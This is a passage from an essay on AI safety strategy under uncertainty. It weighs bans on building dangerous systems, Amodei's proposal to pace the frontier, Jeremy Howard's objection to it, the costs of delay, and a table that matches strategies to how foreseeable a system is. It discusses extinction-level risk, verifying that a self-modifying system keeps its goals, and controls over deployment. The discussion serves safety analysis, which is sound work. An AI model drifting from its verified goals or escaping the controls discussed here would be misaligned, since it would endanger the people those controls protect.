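3. The system would then know the result of some of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts step 1. So no such procedure exists.

Step 1 is plausible for the details of a decision, but it isn't true of every property of one. A chess program that provably never makes an illegal move still has to compute which legal move to make. A system could likewise establish that it will act safely without predicting what it will do, so the argument doesn't rule out a proof of safety.

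Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. For example, one of them can be fairly confident, without thinking about it in detail, of not having ice cream for dinner. But they want these predictions to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no way to establish such a margin for the systems likely to become generally intelligent.

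Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a system's possible harms include human extinction, the people who want to deploy it should have to show that it is safe, and that until they can, safety researchers should also study how to prevent its creation. This practical conclusion doesn't depend on proving that safe AI is impossible. Because their argument rests on intuitions that could be wrong, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think it should discourage other safety research.

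A ban would still require regulators to predict which research might lead to a dangerous system and how companies and governments would respond. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that political will has greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so people can have some control over how a technology develops. But they also suggest that by 2035 personal computers may be as powerful as today's supercomputers, in which case enforcement might require limits on personal computers or widespread surveillance. They prefer to look for less intrusive controls, such as having providers of computing power screen customers' programs, as some laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. They admit that none of the options is appealing and that stricter rules would give people more reason to evade them.

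Slowing down is a milder response. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. These measures don't require anyone to predict a superintelligence, but pacing still depends partly on good forecasts because the evaluators would need to recognise when a system was becoming too dangerous to continue.

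One objection is that the companies calling for a slowdown might benefit from it. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who argued in June that if the company with the best model believes progress should slow, it should stop using that model for research on more advanced AI but still give everyone else access. Howard complained that Anthropic, which he considered the leading company, was doing the opposite. He himself opposes slowing the use of AI to improve AI, and wants it to be as widely available as possible.

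Howard's rule wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, though he says it would by definition. The company in second place could use the leader's model to overtake it. The new leader would then have to stop, but a third company could overtake it in the same way. The rule might keep power from concentrating in one company while still allowing AI to advance quickly. Howard's complaint still shows that a slowdown needs rules that apply to the companies proposing it.

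Delay would also make people wait longer for any medicines or other benefits that advanced AI might bring. If a year's delay would sacrifice 0.1% of everything people stand to gain, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who reject a pause may think we would lose more than this by waiting, or that companies would waste the year. They may also expect less careful developers to use the time to catch up, in which case a pause could increase the risk.

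A slowdown would fail if companies kept advancing in secret or moved their work to countries with weaker rules. It would also fail if it held but nobody used the extra time to learn how to make the next system safer.

### Matching the strategy to the uncertainty

The best strategy depends on how much of a system's behaviour people can still foresee, and on whether they could recover from a mistake:

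| What people can foresee | Suitable strategy |
|---|---|
| How often the system will fail, with failures that people can repair | Forecast its behaviour, score the forecasts and use the system where they are reliable |
| What the next system will be like, but not those several generations later | Take small steps, with a safety case for each |
| What the system wants, but not how it will get it | Verify the goal, and prove that the system will keep it when it modifies itself |
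| Neither what the system wants nor what its actions will lead to | Don't build it yet |

One system can belong in several rows. People may be able to forecast how often a language model gives wrong answers about tax but have little idea what it would do with control of a power grid. They could reasonably use it for tax questions and keep it away from the grid.

The strategies also take different amounts of time. Developers can start scoring forecasts now, using models they already have. Verifying a final goal, or proving that a self-modifying system will keep it, may take many years and may be impossible. If people expect to need those methods, they have to start developing them while forecasts and small steps are still enough. A slowdown would give them more time.

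Developers should decide in advance which results would make them stop relying on forecasts or small steps. Otherwise, when a safety case fails, a company with a valuable new model will have a strong incentive to explain the failure away.
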